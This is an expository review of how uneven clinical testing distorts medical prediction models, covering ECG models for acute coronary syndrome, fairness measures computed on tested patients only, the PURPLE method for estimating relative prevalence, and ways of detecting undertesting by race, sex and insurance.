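The disease is acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. The MSD Manual's *Overview of Acute Coronary Syndromes (ACS)* divides it into three types: STEMI, a heart attack with an ECG pattern called ST elevation; NSTEMI, a heart attack without that pattern; and unstable angina, in which blood flow falls but no heart muscle dies. Patients with NSTEMI or unstable angina can have a normal ECG. An ECG alone is not enough to diagnose unstable angina, according to *Development and evaluation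 of an artificial intelligence-based electrocardiogram prediction model*.

Schubert and colleagues used two public datasets. One covers 18,909 patients in Chongqing, China, all of whom had angiography. The other, from an emergency department in Boston, includes 2,437 visits followed within ten days by cardiac catheterization (the procedure used for angiography) and 65,854 followed by neither catheterization nor a stress test.

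They first took three ECG foundation models, large neural networks already trained on many ECGs, and trained them further on the catheterized Boston patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. For untested patients, whose arteries no one had examined, the outcome was instead a major cardiac event or death within 30 days.

| Model | AUC for stent or bypass, catheterized patients | AUC for 30-day events, untested patients |
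|---|---|---|
| ST-MEM | 0.770 | 0.478 |
| ECGFounder | 0.745 | 0.422 |
| ECGFlow | 0.740 | 0.381 |

Among untested patients, all three models did worse than chance at predicting these events, and also at predicting death alone.

In the second experiment, Schubert and colleagues used the Chongqing data to train models that differed only in the diagnosis they predicted, then applied them to the Boston patients. One diagnosis was occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI), a heart attack in which an artery is completely or almost completely blocked.

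| Training target | AUC for that target, Chongqing | AUC for stent or bypass, catheterized Boston patients | AUC for 30-day events, untested Boston patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMI | 0.866 | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| STEMI | 0.908 | 0.638 | 0.693 |
| NSTEMI | 0.737 | 0.626 | 0.680 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.648 | 0.687 | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.486 | 0.310 |

Among untested patients, the event rate rose from 2.7% in the lowest tenth of OMI scores to 30.5% in the highest, but it fell from 34.3% to 5.7% across the same range of the unstable angina model's scores. For the model that predicts any acute coronary syndrome, event rates were high at both ends of the scores and lower in the middle. Schubert and colleagues attribute this to a mixture of real signs of heart attack and misleading patterns from patients whom clinicians tested despite an unremarkable ECG. Unstable angina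 accounts for 70% of the acute coronary syndrome cases in the Chongqing training data.

### What else could explain the reversal?

These results fit the proposed mechanism, but other explanations also fit some of them. The unstable angina result looks the most dramatic but is probably the weakest evidence. In the Chongqing data, no patient is labeled with both a heart attack and unstable angina, so the unstable angina model was trained with heart attack patients as negative examples. Training therefore favored low scores for ECGs that show a heart attack, yet heart attacks are among the events later used to evaluate the model. The model also ranked 30-day events backwards among catheterized patients, with an AUC of 0.402, so the reversal doesn't depend on applying it to untested patients. The NSTEMI result also complicates the proposed explanation. Schubert and colleagues had listed NSTEMI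 among the targets that an ECG might not reveal well, yet its model performed almost as well as the STEMI model among untested patients.

The comparison for the foundation models changes both the patients and the outcome, from stents and bypasses in catheterized patients to cardiac events in untested ones. The Chongqing models can be compared on the same outcome, 30-day events, in both groups. The AUC of the model for any acute coronary syndrome was 0.573 among catheterized patients and 0.517 among untested ones, a much smaller drop than from 0.687 to 0.517.

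Cardiac events are also an imperfect measure of missed disease, because some missed blockages cause no event within 30 days and some events have other causes. Among the untested Boston visits, 12.7% led to an event, which seems high if doctors saw no heart problem in most of these patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, found a rate of 1.1% among untested emergency patients at a large hospital, after excluding patients in poor health and those whose doctors had already found signs of heart damage. Their sample also included visits for complaints such as a sprained ankle, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that many of the Boston events happened to patients whose doctors already knew about their heart problems.

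Doctors may have left such patients untested because they were too frail for an invasive procedure. If frail patients often have certain ECG patterns and seldom receive stents, a model trained to predict stents would give those patterns low scores. Frail patients also die more often, so the ranking would reverse even if doctors had missed no blockages. Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked for this in their own study by looking at high-risk patients who had received no ECG. They reasoned that doctors who suspected a heart problem would order an ECG even for a frail patient. Event rates in this group were still high. This check won't work for ECG models, because every patient in the data has an ECG.

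Treatment can reverse a risk ranking even when every patient is tested. *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (Abbas, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) examines a bladder cancer trial that required regular examinations for everyone. Cancer returned in 45.1% of patients at the earliest stage but in 28.4% of those at the next stage, probably because doctors treated advanced cancers more aggressively. A model trained on these data also predicted lower risk at the later stage. In the heart study, doctors could treat the blockages they found in catheterized patients, so treatment may also have affected how the models ranked those patients' risk of 30-day events.

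A model can also rank untested patients in the right order. Mullainathan and Obermeyer predicted test results from 16,405 features of each patient's record, and the rate of cardiac events among untested patients rose with predicted risk, reaching 15.6% in the highest-risk group. More detailed inputs capture more of the signs of disease. But their model also learned from cardiac events among untested patients, so the result doesn't show that a model trained only on tested patients would have ranked untested patients correctly.

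The simulation shows that the mechanism can reverse a ranking. The heart study shows that models can perform well on catheterized patients but rank untested patients' outcomes backwards. However, it can't show how much of this reversal is due to hidden disease rather than frailty, treatment or the use of a different outcome measure.

### Choosing a target that the input can reveal

Schubert and colleagues propose training a model only on the part of the disease that its input can reveal, such as occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI) for an ECG model. In their simulation, a model trained only on visible disease had an AUC of 0.638 among untested patients, the same as a model weighted by the true testing probabilities. This approach doesn't require information about why clinicians tested each patient, but it does require labels that distinguish visible from hidden disease.

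The simulation favours this remedy because the alarm signal depends only on hidden disease. In a real emergency department, a patient with a blocked artery may have both an abnormal ECG and severe pain. Unrecorded information would then also distort the risks the model learns for visible disease, although it might still rank patients correctly.

The narrower target also leaves out some patients. An OMI model isn't designed to find unstable angina. In the simulation, the model trained on visible disease gave less accurate probabilities for the whole disease than the model with ideal weights. Schubert and colleagues note a similar choice in breast cancer. Some early cancers appear on a mammogram as small calcium deposits, while invasive lobular cancer can be invisible. A model that reads only mammograms could target the visible cancers, but a clinic would need another way to find the rest.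 Alternatively, the model could also use symptoms, blood tests or other information, so that less of the disease is hidden. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) also recommends changing the target for models that predict recovery after cardiac arrest, where better estimates of missing outcomes don't resolve what those outcomes would have been.

Developers can sometimes keep the original target and force predicted risk to rise with a feature known to be harmful. Abbas and colleagues did this for seven features, including tumour stage, without reducing the AUC. The model then made almost no use of tumour stage, so the constraint removed the incorrect effect but didn't recover the true one. In the worked example, this constraint would give patients with reassuring and worrying ECGs the same predicted risk of 14.9%. The method also requires features whose effect on risk is known in advance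 to be positive or negative, which a raw ECG tracing doesn't provide.

Developers who compare models only on tested patients might choose the worse prediction target. Among catheterized patients in Boston, the model for any acute coronary syndrome predicted stents and bypasses better than the model for occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI), with an AUC of 0.687 against 0.636. Among untested patients, the acute coronary syndrome model was barely better than chance at predicting cardiac events, while the OMI model had an AUC of 0.709.

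## How does unequal testing distort comparisons between groups?

Hospitals and researchers compare groups of patients to find out whether a risk model works equally well for each group, whether decisions based on the model are fair, and which group has a higher rate of a disease. All three comparisons depend on records of who is sick, and uneven testing makes those records less complete for some groups than for others.

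### A model's accuracy in each group

Chang and colleagues examined when uneven testing makes a model rank patients less well in one group than in another. They assumed that untested patients are labelled negative, but judged the models against true disease status. They measured ranking with the AUC within each group and a cross-group AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a sick patient from one group above a healthy patient from the other. If a model reliably ranks sick patients in group 0 above healthy patients in group 1, but doesn't reliably rank sick patients in group 1 above healthy patients in group 0, a hospital that treats the highest-ranked patients will overlook more cases in group 1.

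In the simplest setting, both groups have the same mix of recorded features, and patients with the same features have the same risk in either group. A model that doesn't use a patient's group is therefore equally accurate in both, even if clinicians test one group far less. The missing tests may reduce the model's accuracy, but by the same amount in both groups.

In the second setting, the groups have different features, but the same features carry the same risk in each group. For example, one group might have more high blood pressure and so more heart disease. In the third setting, the groups have the same mix of features, but those features relate to disease differently, as when heart attacks cause different symptoms in women and men. Chang and colleagues proved a theorem for each of these two settings about when the gaps between groups disappear.

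The theorem for different features assumes that patients are sick if a score calculated from their features is above a cut-off and healthy if it is below. It also assumes that scores in the two groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, and that clinicians test all patients whose scores exceed a threshold for their group, plus a small random fraction of the rest. Under these assumptions, both gaps shrink to zero as the data grow, provided that clinicians don't undertest the higher-risk group. Undertesting the lower-risk group doesn't create a gap.

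The difference comes from patients whose scores lie between the two testing thresholds, where clinicians test everyone in one group and almost no one in the other. Suppose all of these patients are sick, and the higher-risk group makes up 60% of them at a lower score and 80% at a higher score. If clinicians test 5% of the undertested group, the share with a positive label is:

| | At the lower score | At the higher score |
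|---|---|---|
| Clinicians undertest the lower-risk group | 62% | 81% |
| Clinicians undertest the higher-risk group | 43% | 24% |

In the first row, positive labels become more common as the score rises, so the labels keep patients in the right order. In the second row, positive labels become rarer as the score rises, so a model trained on them learns that a higher score means lower risk.

In the theorem for groups whose features relate differently to disease, the model can use group as an input. In each group, a weighted sum of the features determines who is sick, and clinicians also use a weighted sum to decide whom to test. If the two sets of weights are proportional, the gaps again shrink to zero. Chang and colleagues call this condition "parallel boundaries", because on a graph of the features, the line between sick and healthy patients is parallel to the line between tested and untested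 ones. Clinicians may set the testing threshold too high for a group, but they then miss mainly its lowest-scoring cases, so the ranking by risk is preserved. If they judge women by symptoms typical of men, the lines cross, and they miss some women at high risk while testing others at low risk.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In both theorems, no healthy patient gets a positive label, and every sick patient has at least a small chance of one. With unlimited data, a perfectly flexible model given each patient's group would therefore rank every sick patient above every healthy one, whatever thresholds clinicians used. Gaps in a simulation of these settings must come from limited data or a less flexible model.

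### How large are the gaps in simulation?

Chang and colleagues simulated patients with ten features each. They trained each model on 2,000 patients, evaluated it on 20,000, and repeated this 100 times. In the setting with different features, patients were sick if their score was at least 5. Clinicians tested everyone above their group's threshold and 5% of the rest, so they found every case in a group with a threshold of 5 but missed many in a group with a threshold of 7.

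| Testing thresholds | AUC, lower-risk group | AUC, higher-risk group | AUC gap | Cross-group AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for both groups | 0.983 | 0.990 | 0.007 | 0.039 |
| 7 for the lower-risk group, 5 for the other | 0.974 | 0.984 | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| 5 for the lower-risk group, 7 for the other | 0.850 | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.166 |

Undertesting the lower-risk group left an AUC gap of at most 0.01. This group has fewer cases to miss, so its missing labels harm the model less. Undertesting the higher-risk group widened both gaps and made the model worse for everyone.

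The lower-risk group then had the lower AUC, even though clinicians had found all of its cases. The model wasn't given patients' group, so it probably learned from the undertested group that scores just above 5 carry little risk. Most sick patients in the lower-risk group have such scores. An analyst who assumed that the group with the lower AUC was the undertested one would pick the wrong group.

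The gap also depends on how much the groups overlap. When clinicians used a threshold of 6.6 for the higher-risk group, the median AUC gap was 0.09 if features varied little within each group and 0.01 if they varied widely.

In the third setting, Chang and colleagues changed how features related to disease in one group, so that its disease boundary was no longer parallel to the testing boundary. When they reversed the effect of four of the ten features, that group's AUC fell from 0.976 to 0.844 at a testing threshold of 5, and to 0.710 at 7. The other group's AUC stayed at 0.977.

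A gap appeared even when the features had the same effects in both groups, which made the groups identical. With a threshold of 7 for one group, the AUCs were 0.977 and 0.834. The boundaries are parallel here, so the theorem predicts no gap with unlimited data, but 2,000 patients were evidently far too few. The earlier result for identical groups doesn't apply either, because it covers only models that can't tell the groups apart. The fully tested group's AUC stayed the same no matter how many cases clinicians missed in the other group, which suggests that the model learned each group's risks separately. Giving a model access to group membership may therefore limit the harm to predictions for the undertested group, while withholding it can worsen predictions for both.

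These results depend on strong assumptions. In real records, patients with identical features often differ in whether they have the disease, and clinicians don't apply a single threshold to a score. Chang and colleagues expect their assumptions to hold in part, but say the extent is unclear. They also treat a test result as a final diagnosis, although doctors can revise a diagnosis later.

A small AUC gap between groups is also weak evidence that a model is well calibrated or that few cases are missed. In the simulation with a threshold of 7 for the lower-risk group, clinicians missed nearly all of that group's cases, yet the AUC gap was 0.010. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the risks, a group's AUC would not change if the model underestimated every risk in that group by the same proportion.

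In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of missing positive labels in seven real datasets, including chest X-rays and images of skin conditions. They changed some of a disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative and evaluated the models on unaltered data. They found that these false negatives were a more serious source of unfairness than having too few patients from the group in the training data. They chose which labels to change without regard to risk, but clinicians' missed cases tend to follow a pattern.

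### Fairness checked only on tested patients

Outside a simulation, developers often use only tested patients to check whether a model is fair. One common standard, equal opportunity, requires a model to flag the same share of sick patients in every group. Developers can meet it by choosing a separate risk threshold for each group. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) shows that if developers choose these thresholds using selected cases, the model can still be unfair across the whole population, a problem the paper calls "residual unfairness".

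Suppose groups A and B each have 100 sick patients with the same distribution of risk scores, and all the scores are correct. Clinicians test most of A's sick patients but few of B's who score below the highest level.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients with high, medium and low scores | 40, 40, 20 | 40, 40, 20 |
| Sick patients tested at each level | 40, 40, 10 | 40, 4, 1 |
| Scores the model flags after the adjustment | High and medium | High only |
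| Share of tested sick patients flagged | 80/90 = 89% | 40/45 = 89% |
| Share of all sick patients flagged | 80% | 40% |

The model looks perfectly fair among tested patients, but it flags twice as many of the sick patients in A as in B. In this example, the fairness adjustment causes the problem. If the model flagged high and medium scores in both groups, it would flag 80% of the sick patients in each. Among tested patients, however, that rule seems to favour B, where it flags 98% of the sick patients, compared with 89% in A. A developer trying to remove this apparent advantage would raise B's threshold.

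When the evaluation moves from tested patients to all patients, the share of sick patients that the model misses rises by 9 percentage points in A (from 11% to 20%) and by 49 points in B (from 11% to 60%). Kallus and Zhou prove that the residual unfairness equals the difference between these two changes, which is the 40-point gap in the last row of the table.

Kallus and Zhou describe the cause of the distortion as "disparate benefit of the doubt". In their main example, a lender accepts applicants with modest scores from one group but demands higher scores from the other. Accepted members of the second group therefore have unusually high scores, so a strict threshold seems to treat them well. In a simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, Kallus and Zhou examined rules that approved equal shares of creditworthy borrowers from both groups in the training data. When that share was between 58%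 and 95%, applying the rule to all applicants disadvantaged the less privileged group.

They also trained a model on New York's stop-and-frisk records to choose whom the police should search for weapons. They set its thresholds so that, among people the police had stopped, it would wrongly target 11% of unarmed people in every racial group. After they reweighted the records to represent the whole city, the rate was still 11% for White people, but it was 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for White Hispanic people.

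This reweighting used only race and police precinct. It assumed that, within each precinct and racial group, people the police stopped and people they did not stop were alike in every other respect, including how often they showed any of 30 recorded reasons for suspicion. That seems unlikely, since officers stop people for those reasons. The figures show how residual unfairness can arise in real data, but they are not reliable estimates of its size.

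A hospital has better information for reweighting because it has records of untested patients. In the example above, an analyst could count each tested patient in B with a medium score ten times and the one with a low score 20 times. This recovers the original 40, 40 and 20 patients and shows that the model finds only 40% of B's cases. The method works only because testing in the example depends solely on score and group, and even then one patient represents 20.

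Other choices about whom to include can also affect comparisons between groups. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Cohort Selection Criteria*, Haghighathoseini, Wojtusiak and colleagues created up to 64 versions of a cohort of patients hospitalised with COVID-19. For example, they varied whether a case required a positive laboratory test or only a diagnosis code, and whether to exclude patients with no exact admission time. These choices changed how well models predicted death in hospital, and the effect differed by gender, race and ethnicity.

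### Filling in the missing outcomes

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, study lenders and other decision-makers whose choices affect the people they will assess later. They prove that three common measures of fairness can show no disparity among accepted applicants even when there is one among all applicants. For example, the people a lender accepts from each group could have similar repayment prospects even if the rejected applicants differ widely between groups.

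Equal opportunity compares the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender accepts in each group. This comparison can't be made using only accepted applicants. Among them, the share is 100% in every group by definition, so the measured disparity is always zero. Likewise, a hospital can't learn what share of its sick patients clinicians test by looking only at tested patients.

Valdrighi and colleagues instead use a model to predict the missing outcomes. This makes it possible to include everyone, but errors in the predictions can create or hide a disparity. For a comparison of disease rates between groups 1 and 0, their result is:

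measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀).

Here r is the share of a group without test results, and ε is the model's average overestimate of the disease rate among those patients. A group with accurate predictions can still have a large error if clinicians leave most of it untested. The errors cancel only if rε is the same in both groups. Labelling untested patients as negative is the special case where the model predicts zero for all of them.

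In the earlier two-group example, both groups have a true disease rate of 10%. If a model trained only on tested patients were used to fill in the missing results, the estimated rates would be 14% for A and 20% for B. The imputed data would include every patient but still show a false gap of 6 percentage points.

Valdrighi and colleagues show that the true gap stays below a chosen limit if the measured gap and the error term are each below half that limit. The error term is hard to check because it depends on people whose outcomes are missing. They estimate it by reweighting people accepted under earlier versions of the decision policy. Reweighting requires overlap and assumes that decisions depended only on recorded features.

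They built these conditions into a learning algorithm and tested it in simulations based partly on real data. In the lending simulation, the disparity was the difference between groups in the share of creditworthy applicants accepted. Four existing algorithms, three of which were designed to limit the disparity using only accepted applicants, left an average disparity of 0.30 to 0.41. The new algorithm reduced it to 0.03, compared with 0.05 for an algorithm that had access to everyone's true outcome.

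The new algorithm earned a smaller total reward as a result, about 1,246 compared with about 1,630 for the four existing ones. It accepted more high-risk applicants, partly to make the accepted group more like the rejected one. In a simulation of school admissions, its disparity was 0.12, well above the target of 0.05, but the algorithm with access to the true outcomes did no better.

### Comparing how common a disease is

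Researchers often compare diagnosis rates to find out in which group a disease is more common. If there are no false diagnoses, a group's diagnosis rate is its prevalence (the share of the group with the disease) multiplied by the share of its cases that clinicians find. The ratio of two diagnosis rates therefore equals the ratio of prevalences only if clinicians find the same share of cases in both groups.

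*Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson) proposes a method called PURPLE to estimate the ratio of prevalence between two groups when those shares differ. It doesn't estimate the prevalence in either group, but the ratio alone can guide policy. An earlier version of the work, *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021), gives the example of diabetes among Native Americans. The US Congress created a special programme to address it after hundreds of papers reported its high relative prevalence.

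PURPLE makes three assumptions:

- Everyone with a diagnosis has the condition.
- Within a group, clinicians diagnose the same share of cases whatever the patient's recorded symptoms. This share can differ between groups.
- Patients with the same recorded symptoms are equally likely to have the condition, whichever group they belong to.

Write c_g for the share of cases that clinicians diagnose in group g. The assumptions then give

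P(diagnosis | x, g) = P(Y = 1 | x) × c_g.

This is the earlier formula for untested-as-negative labelling, with a multiplier that depends on group but not on symptoms. PURPLE fits both terms on the right to the recorded diagnoses. The data can't determine their absolute levels, because doubling every risk and halving every c_g would predict the same diagnoses. But doubling every risk also doubles both groups' average risks, so the ratio between those averages, which is the estimate of relative prevalence, stays the same.

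For example, suppose that some patients have injuries that may suggest violence by a partner:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with the injuries | 10% | 40% |
| Diagnosis rate among patients with the injuries | 8% | 4% |
| Diagnosis rate among other patients | 2% | 1% |
| Overall diagnosis rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average relative risk | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 | 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 |

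In both groups, patients with the injuries are four times as likely to be diagnosed as patients without them, so PURPLE gives them a relative risk of 4 and everyone else a relative risk of 1. Patients in B are half as likely to be diagnosed as patients in A with the same symptoms. Under PURPLE's assumption that these patients have the same risk, this means that clinicians find half as large a share of the cases in B as in A. PURPLE therefore estimates that the condition is 2.2/1.3, or 1.7, times as common in B, while the raw diagnosis rates suggest that it is slightly less common there.

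### Estimates for intimate partner violence

Shanmugam and colleagues used PURPLE to study violence by intimate partners, citing an estimate that clinicians correctly diagnose only about 25% of cases. They analysed 15.4 million emergency department visits by adult women from a 2019 national US sample, and 293,297 visits to a Boston hospital. They used diagnosis codes as the recorded symptoms. The table shows the estimated prevalence in each group divided by the prevalence among all other patients in the comparison.

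| Group | National sample | Boston hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on Medicaid | 2.44 ± 0.07 | 2.65 ± 0.31 |
| Patients on Medicare | 0.37 ± 0.01 | 0.38 ± 0.04 |
| White patients | 0.82 ± 0.02 | Imprecise |
| Patients not legally married | Not recorded | 1.48 ± 0.21 |
| Residents of central counties in large metropolitan areas | 1.18 ± 0.02 | Not recorded |
| Residents of the lowest-income quarter of postal areas | 1.16 ± 0.02 | Not recorded |
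| Residents of the highest-income quarter of postal areas | 0.87 ± 0.03 | Not recorded |

The ± figures are standard deviations across five random splits of the same data. They don't reflect uncertainty about PURPLE's assumptions.

Correcting for missed diagnoses made the most difference for income. Raw diagnosis rates showed no consistent trend, while PURPLE estimated that violence is less common at higher incomes, as earlier research has consistently found. If the estimates are right, clinicians recognise a smaller share of cases among poorer women. For many other comparisons, the raw rates and PURPLE gave similar trends.

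The two datasets make different insurance comparisons, so their results don't independently confirm each other. The Boston data identify insurance only for patients on Medicaid or Medicare, so the two Boston ratios give the same comparison in opposite directions (1/2.65 is 0.38). The national sample also includes women with other insurance or none.

The insurance comparisons produced the largest ratios, but they may violate the assumption that the same symptoms carry the same risk across groups. Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over, and Shanmugam and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of partner violence among people with the same symptoms depends on age. The model's inputs were diagnosis codes and didn't include age.

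### What can make the estimate wrong?

No one knows the true ratios in these hospital data, so Shanmugam and colleagues also tested PURPLE on simulated health conditions, using real patients' diagnosis codes as symptoms. Some existing methods produced ratios more than four times too high, while PURPLE's estimates were close to the true ratios. However, these simulations satisfied PURPLE's assumptions. In separate tests on fully simulated data, its estimates became somewhat less accurate as false diagnoses rose to 20% of all diagnoses.

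Analysts can check some of the assumptions by comparing PURPLE with a model that lets symptoms affect diagnosis differently in each group. If the less restricted model predicts diagnoses better, at least one assumption is wrong. Analysts can also check whether PURPLE's predicted diagnosis rates are well calibrated in each group. The partner violence analyses passed both checks.

Neither check can detect a difference in risk that is proportionally the same for all symptoms. If clinicians in the example found every case in both groups, and patients in B had half the risk of patients in A with the same symptoms, the recorded diagnoses would not change and PURPLE would still fit them perfectly. But the condition would be slightly less common in B, as the raw rates suggest, and the estimate of 1.7 would be wrong.

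Shanmugam and colleagues argue that PURPLE remains useful in a plausible version of this situation, where the group with the higher prevalence also has a risk that is higher by a constant factor at the same symptoms. They prove that PURPLE then underestimates how much more common the condition is in that group. They conclude that when PURPLE finds a group to be disproportionately affected, policymakers can be confident that it is.

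The proof supports the lower bound but not that conclusion. In the alternative just described, A has both the higher prevalence and the higher risk at the same symptoms, so the proof's assumptions hold. The condition is 1.18 times as common in A as in B, but PURPLE estimates a ratio of 0.59. This is a valid lower bound, but because it is below 1, it makes B appear to be the more affected group. To rule out such a reversal, an analyst needs outside evidence about which group has the higher prevalence, or about how much risk at the same symptoms differs between groups.

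PURPLE's estimate can also be wrong if clinicians recognise some presentations of a condition more readily than others. Suppose that, in both groups, they are twice as likely to diagnose a case when the patient has the injuries. The injuries then double the risk instead of quadrupling it, and the true ratio between B and A is 1.4/1.1, or about 1.3, instead of 1.7. This again leaves the model's fit unchanged, because the pattern is the same in both groups.

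Shanmugam and colleagues found only small errors when they simulated diagnosis rates that depended on one feature. The errors could be larger for a disease that clinicians diagnose with a test, because they usually choose whom to test based on symptoms. They are much more likely to test a heart attack patient who has crushing chest pain than one who only feels tired. This violates PURPLE's assumption that symptoms don't affect the chance of finding a case.

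## How can undertesting be detected, and how much has been found?

Medical records don't contain a patient's true risk, so researchers rely on indirect evidence of undertesting. They compare testing rates among patients with similar records, compare how often tests come back positive, or follow untested patients to see who later falls ill.

### Comparing testing rates in similar patients

Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, compared how often Black and White adults received seven common laboratory tests in two US emergency departments. They analysed 336,824 visits to a Boston hospital from 2011 to 2019 and 541,310 visits to a hospital in Ann Arbor, Michigan, from 2015 to 2022. The Boston records come from MIMIC-IV, the dataset in which Chang, Sjoding and Wiens had found gaps in raw testing rates.

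White patients were typically nine years older, and nurses rated their needs as slightly more urgent on average, so we would expect some difference in testing. To account for this, Chang and colleagues paired each visit by a Black patient, where possible, with a visit by a White patient of the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score. The triage score is a nurse's rating of urgency on arrival, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The pairing left 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Michigan.

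| Test | White patients, Boston | Black patients, Boston | Difference in Boston, percentage points | Difference in Michigan, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Metabolic panel (blood chemistry) | 63.2% | 61.7% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Troponin | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 | −2.2 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Matching removed most of the raw gap in blood count testing, which had been 9.1 points in Boston. It reversed the gap for troponin, which White patients received more often overall but less often than Black patients with the same matched characteristics.

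The remaining gaps are small in absolute terms, but they can still affect a model. Black patients in Boston were about 8% less likely than matched White patients to have a blood culture. If the same shortfall applied to infected patients, labelling untested patients as negative would lower a model's estimate of Black patients' infection risk by about 8% relative to White patients. The shortfall among infected patients could be larger or smaller, because no one knows which untested patients were infected.

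The paper is inconsistent about BNP, a blood marker of heart failure. According to its results section, the differences in BNP testing were "not statistically significant at both institutions", but the discussion says White patients were significantly less likely to get the test. The first wording could mean that the difference was significant at only one hospital, but even then BNP would be weak evidence of a gap in testing.

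Exact matching also excludes many patients. In Boston, it kept 51% of visits by Black patients and 19% of those by White patients. Patients with unusual complaints are harder to match, so the results mainly describe patients with common complaints. Chang and colleagues didn't match on chronic illnesses or medical history, partly because these records could reflect earlier bias. They acknowledge that the gaps could come from too little testing in one group or too much in the other.

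### When the triage score hides or creates a gap

Matching on triage score makes patients comparable only if nurses score equally ill patients the same way. Imagine a group of Black patients and a group of White patients, each with 100 severely ill and 100 mildly ill people. Nurses give an urgent score to all the severely ill White patients but only 60 of the severely ill Black patients. Everyone else gets a non-urgent score.

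If clinicians follow the score, they test 80% of patients with an urgent score and 20% of the rest. If they judge illness for themselves, they test 80% of severely ill patients and 20% of mildly ill ones. The testing rates are then:

| How clinicians decide | Patients compared | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| They follow the score | Urgent score | 80% | 80% |
| They follow the score | Non-urgent score | 20% | 20% |
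| They follow the score | Severely ill | 80% | 56% |
| They judge illness themselves | Urgent score | 80% | 80% |
| They judge illness themselves | Non-urgent score | 20% | 37% |
| They judge illness themselves | Severely ill | 80% | 80% |

Matching patients on the score hides a 24-point testing gap among the severely ill when clinicians follow the score. If clinicians instead judge illness for themselves, matching shows a gap where none exists, because 40 of the Black patients with non-urgent scores are severely ill and the group therefore receives more tests.

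Chang and colleagues repeated their analysis without matching on triage score and found similar results, including for troponin. Biased scores are therefore less likely to explain the gaps, but the second comparison uses less information about how ill patients were.

They also compared testing separately among patients whom the hospital admitted and those it sent home. Some gaps narrowed, but this doesn't necessarily mean testing was fairer, because test results can influence admission. In Boston, the hospital admitted 37.7% of matched White patients and 35.0% of matched Black patients.

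### Sex, language and insurance in intensive care

In *Potential source of bias in AI models*, Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) examined differences in lactate testing by sex, English proficiency and insurance, as well as race, among intensive care patients with sepsis at the same Boston hospital. Lactate tests help doctors recognise septic shock. The researchers used statistical models, rather than matching patients, to adjust for severity of illness, chronic disease and other characteristics.

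The table compares the odds of a lactate test on the first day and, among patients who had one, the rate of testing during their stay. A value below 1 means less testing for the group named first. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a first-day test | Ratio of testing rates during the stay |
|---|---|---|
| Black and White patients | 1.19 (1.06–1.34) | 1.01 (0.94–1.09) |
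| Asian and White patients | 1.08 (0.93–1.24) | 1.08 (0.95–1.23) |
| Hispanic and White patients | 0.98 (0.89–1.08) | 1.12 (0.99–1.26) |
| Women and men | 1.02 (0.96–1.09) | 0.94 (0.90–0.98) |
| Patients with limited and proficient English | 0.96 (0.86–1.07) | 0.94 (0.86–1.03) |
| Patients with private and other insurance | Not reported | 1.07 (1.02–1.12) |

Women had about 6% fewer tests than men during their stay, and patients with private insurance had about 7% more than other patients. The data show no clear difference by English proficiency but don't rule out a modest one. Black patients were more likely than White patients to have a lactate test on the first day, but matched Black patients at the same hospital were less likely to have a blood culture in the emergency department. A gap in one test therefore doesn't reliably predict gaps in others.

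The discussion section says that privately insured patients had fewer tests, which contradicts the paper's results. The baseline table lists only Medicaid, Medicare and "other" insurance, so the private group may include other kinds of coverage. The same table shows a first-day lactate result for all 15,601 patients in the final cohort, so the analysis of who got a first-day test presumably used a larger group.

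The study also can't detect gaps that arise before intensive care. All its patients had met a research definition of sepsis, and such definitions generally require a clinician to have suspected an infection.

### Comparing test yields

Researchers can also compare test yields, the share of tests that come back positive, between groups without having to find patients with similar records. The economist Gary Becker proposed this kind of comparison for studying discrimination in lending. Applied to medicine, it assumes that clinicians order a test when a patient's risk seems to exceed some threshold. If the threshold is higher for one group, fewer of its low-risk patients get tested, so a larger share of its tests should come back positive.

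*Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (Pierson, 2020) found that COVID-19 tests were positive more often for Black patients than for White patients in every US state with suitable data. By the same reasoning, this suggests that Black patients were undertested.

But the yield is an average over everyone tested, while the bar concerns only the patients who narrowly qualify for a test, so the yield can differ between groups that face the same bar. Researchers call this problem infra-marginality. Pierson gives an example in which half of White patients and half of Black patients have symptoms. Among patients with symptoms, 50% of White patients and 75% of Black patients have COVID-19, and among those without symptoms, 5% of both groups have it. If clinicians test everyone whose risk is above 10%, they test all patients with symptoms and no one else. The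 yield is then 50% for White patients and 75% for Black patients, even though the bar is the same. Any bar for Black patients between 5% and 75% would produce the same tests and results.

Equal yields can also hide undertesting. Suppose half the patients in group 0 have a 20% risk and half have a 60% risk, and clinicians test everyone, so the yield is 40%. In group 1, half the patients have a 20% risk and half have a 40% risk, but clinicians test only those at 40%. The yield is again 40%, yet patients at 20% risk get a test only if they belong to group 0.

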